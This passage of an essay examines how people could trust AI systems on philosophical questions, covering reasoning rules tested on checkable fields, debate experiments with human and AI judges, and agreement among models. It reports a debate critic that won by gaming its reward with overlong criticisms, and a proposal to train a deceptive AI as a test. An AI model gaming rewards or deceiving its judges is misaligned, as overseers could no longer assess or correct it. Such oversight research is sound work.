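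The interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that AIs could evaluate one another as well as the plan requires. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that graders may eventually reach a level where they can't recognise work better than their own. But people in many fields can recognise such work, so it would be a bit surprising if this ability abruptly stopped at some point. It could instead fade gradually, and then no single round would look like a failure. Philosophers could guard against this by asking every generation of AIs for short counterexamples that people can judge. That would catch some mistakes, but not those in arguments too long for people to follow.

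Skill alone may not lead to one answer. Bentham's Bulldog considers whether an ideal follower of Kant might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian, in which case increasing skill could lead to several different views. The reply is that biologists with enough competence can see that evolution is true, and something similar may hold for moral theories. But biologists also had fossils and living species to study, so their example does not show that competence would be enough without such evidence.

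### Ways of reasoning that work on checkable questions

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman suggests that developers could teach an AI rules of good reasoning, so that people would not have to judge philosophy directly. Developers could do this with Anthropic's "constitutional AI", a method of training a model to follow rules written in ordinary language.

One such rule might require an AI to check whether it would accept the same argument if the argument favoured the other side. Another might require it to state its hypothesis before looking at the data. In Bentham's Bulldog's version of the plan, AIs would also differ in how much weight they give to intuitions or simplicity.

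Developers would then test the AIs on questions with knowable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would choose the rules that led to the best results and apply them to philosophy. Shulman wants the set of rules to be small and simple, because a long enough list could contain its authors' favourite answers. He also suggests training an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules. Good rules would make this AI fail but let an honest one succeed.

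Shulman uses scientific publishing to show how much a rule can matter. Perhaps half of the results in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. Some journals now agree to publish a study before anyone knows the result, so researchers cannot choose their hypothesis afterwards. Shulman says these studies hold up about as well as they should.

Questions that people once found hard could provide a tougher test. For example, researchers could see whether an AI can predict quantum mechanics using only the information available in 1900. Success would show that its reasoning works even without decisive evidence, which is closer to the situation in philosophy. But there is only one history to test it on. Training an AI on the right answer about quantum mechanics also gives it a clue about nuclear weapons, so predicting nuclear weapons would no longer be a fresh test.

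Bentham's Bulldog points out that good reasoning about checkable questions may differ from good reasoning about philosophy. Tests on checkable questions also might not distinguish between the rules of reasoning that matter in philosophy. Suppose two AIs forecast elections equally well, but one puts more trust in intuitions about particular cases and the other in general principles. The first says it is wrong to push a bystander in front of a trolley to save five others, and the second says it is right. Their forecasting records give no reason to believe one over the other.

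The plan is more promising when a moral view depends on bad reasoning or false factual claims. Shulman mentions people who wanted to bar women from a profession because, they said, women did not want to enter it. If that had been true, the ban would have been unnecessary. An AI trained to spot such mistakes could point this one out without choosing between moral theories.

Training on checkable questions might also remove some biases from an AI's intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example that people neglect the scale of a problem because they cannot picture it. In a 1992 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. A system that had learned to estimate quantities well might not make this mistake, though it would still need a view about how much birds matter.

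Bentham's Bulldog thinks Shulman's plan is arguably the most promising, and doubts that people could be confident in an AI's philosophy if it failed. The plan at least requires evidence that an AI's methods work in some field. But it is uncertain how much those methods help in philosophy, especially since Cooper and colleagues suspected that training on easily checked problems did not carry over to judging arguments.

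### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. This could help with long arguments. If one AI presents an argument with fifty steps, the other can point to the weakest step, and the judge can concentrate on it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in five experiments with 507 people. Participants judged which of two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development was true. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, other participants questioned a single AI that argued for one statement, whether or not it was true.

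| How people judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, after questioning a single AI | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups voting after a debate, with confident votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped, although individual judges ended only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. Their improvement also looks larger because they started so low. The people who questioned a single AI started ten points higher than the debate judges and finished nine points lower. Confidence was somewhat informative, as participants who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time.

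Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could have been chance. In an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debates about COVID-19, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when criticism helps a weaker AI judge. On programming and logic problems, one model proposed a solution and a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. Adding the critic made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better at this than the judge, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was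 no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first criticism rather than from further replies.

Researchers could identify a good critic in that experiment because the problems had known answers. They would have no answer key for deciding whether the critic was better than the judge on a question about personal identity.

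Debate can also go wrong in training. Kenton and colleagues trained their Gemini model to play both solver and critic, rewarding the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at about 75%, two points higher than without a critic, and stayed high much longer. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing very long criticisms. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, and acknowledged that such limits leave little room for subtle points. Because they could check the solutions, they knew that the critic was winning unfairly. In philosophy, a critic that won almost every debate might look like proof that most philosophical theories are false.

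The main hope behind debate is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when a capable opponent attacks it. That is plausible when the judge can check the disputed point, but less clear for questions that no fact settles. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which used subjective questions, found that AIs argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs. If both debaters lean towards utilitarianism, the utilitarian side may win because the AIs argue for it better, whether or not utilitarianism is correct.

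Philosophers have also long held debates of this kind among themselves. Newcomb's problem has had able advocates on both sides and expert judges since Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and the experts still disagree. AI debaters might find better arguments or explain them more clearly, but they would have to improve on human debate enough to settle such questions.

### Agreement between AIs

Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different AIs and trusting them on the subjects where they agree, since they should converge if they are all finding the truth. Shulman has a similar idea for political disputes, in which people from rival parties, countries and religions could each train an AI to make accurate predictions and then see whether the AIs gave the same answers. He compares this to scientists of different religions who all conclude that dinosaurs existed millions of years ago.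 Agreement would be good evidence that no single developer had rigged the result, but the AIs could still share an unintended error.

How strongly agreement among AIs supports an answer depends on why they agree. Suppose five AIs answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 70% chance of being right, and nobody has any other evidence. If their errors are independent, all five are right 16.8% of the time and all five are wrong 0.24% of the time, so when they all agree, they are right about 98.6% of the time.

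Suppose instead that half the time, all five repeat the same view from the text they were trained on, and that this view is also right 70% of the time. The rest of the time they reason independently, as before. Overall, all five agree and are right 43.4% of the time, and agree and are wrong 15.1% of the time. When they agree, they are right about 74% of the time, so their agreement is only slightly better evidence than one AI's answer.

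The second case probably describes today's models better, since they were trained on much of the same human writing. If they all agree that pain is bad, for example, their agreement may add little to the evidence already provided by the people who wrote that text.

Letting AIs discuss a question can weaken the evidence further. Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to begin with true beliefs and others with false ones, then had them deliberate after a debate. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who alone held the wrong answer. In groups of different models with different personas, lone judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones.

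In groups of seven, deliberation raised the accuracy of mixed groups from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of groups of identical models fell from 51% to 48%, possibly by chance. Requiring groups of three identical models to reach a consensus made them less accurate. It is therefore better to record each AI's answer before the group deliberates.

Models from different companies may not be varied enough, because the companies train on similar text. Developers could add variety by training some AIs mainly on text from different periods or languages, and by giving AIs different rules of reasoning, as in Shulman's plan. Agreement would be most informative when the training text made the conclusion unlikely. If AIs with very different rules all rejected a moral view that almost every author they had read took for granted, they could hardly be repeating those authors. They might still share some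 other flaw, such as a tendency to favour simple theories.

Disagreement would not always be a bad sign, since AIs that do human-like philosophy for different communities might rightly give different answers.

### Using an AI's arguments and trusting its conclusions

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes combining several of these methods and trusting AIs where the results converge. The essay, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, provided that the AIs pass certain tests first. For philosophy, it suggests benchmarks and a survey of professional philosophers on whether AIs are better than the best humans. It also says AIs should first have made good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company.

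It would be easy to survey philosophers on whether an AI reasons better than they do, but the survey would rely on their ability to judge philosophical reasoning, which Dai doubts people have. Some might say yes because the AI had charmed them, and others might say no because they did not want a machine to surpass them. Blind comparisons of particular arguments would be more useful than asking for an overall verdict. Success in running a company would show practical judgment, but an AI could run one very well while being wrong about whether fish suffer.

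Wei Dai would set a higher standard. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Dai discussed whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs on crucial questions about the long-run future. Dai suggests in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against AI persuasion may require such a solution, which may take several decades or more to find. Someone with a correct account of good philosophical reasoning could check an argument against it instead of relying on how convincing the argument felt.

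But people would also have to recognise that the account was correct, which is itself a philosophical judgment. Dai acknowledged this in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, and hoped that a correct account might look obviously right to many people. If that can happen with an account of all philosophical reasoning, people can presumably also recognise some good individual arguments before they have the full account.

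People who can follow an argument, as Gettier's readers could, do not need to trust its author. An AI's counterexample could convince them even if nobody knew how good the AI was at philosophy in general. People need to trust the AI itself when its argument is too long or unfamiliar to assess, or when it has to act before anyone can check its reasoning. Superhuman ability would also be most valuable in these cases.

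The either-or argument is about whether an AI needs examples from philosophers to reason well. Even if an AI can reason well without them, people could lack good grounds for trusting it, or could trust a worse AI that sounded more convincing. Philosophers might therefore have little to teach a capable AI but still need to examine it. Their verdicts could also affect which AI people get. If graders prefer the model with more familiar conclusions, a company may release it and abandon one that reasons better.
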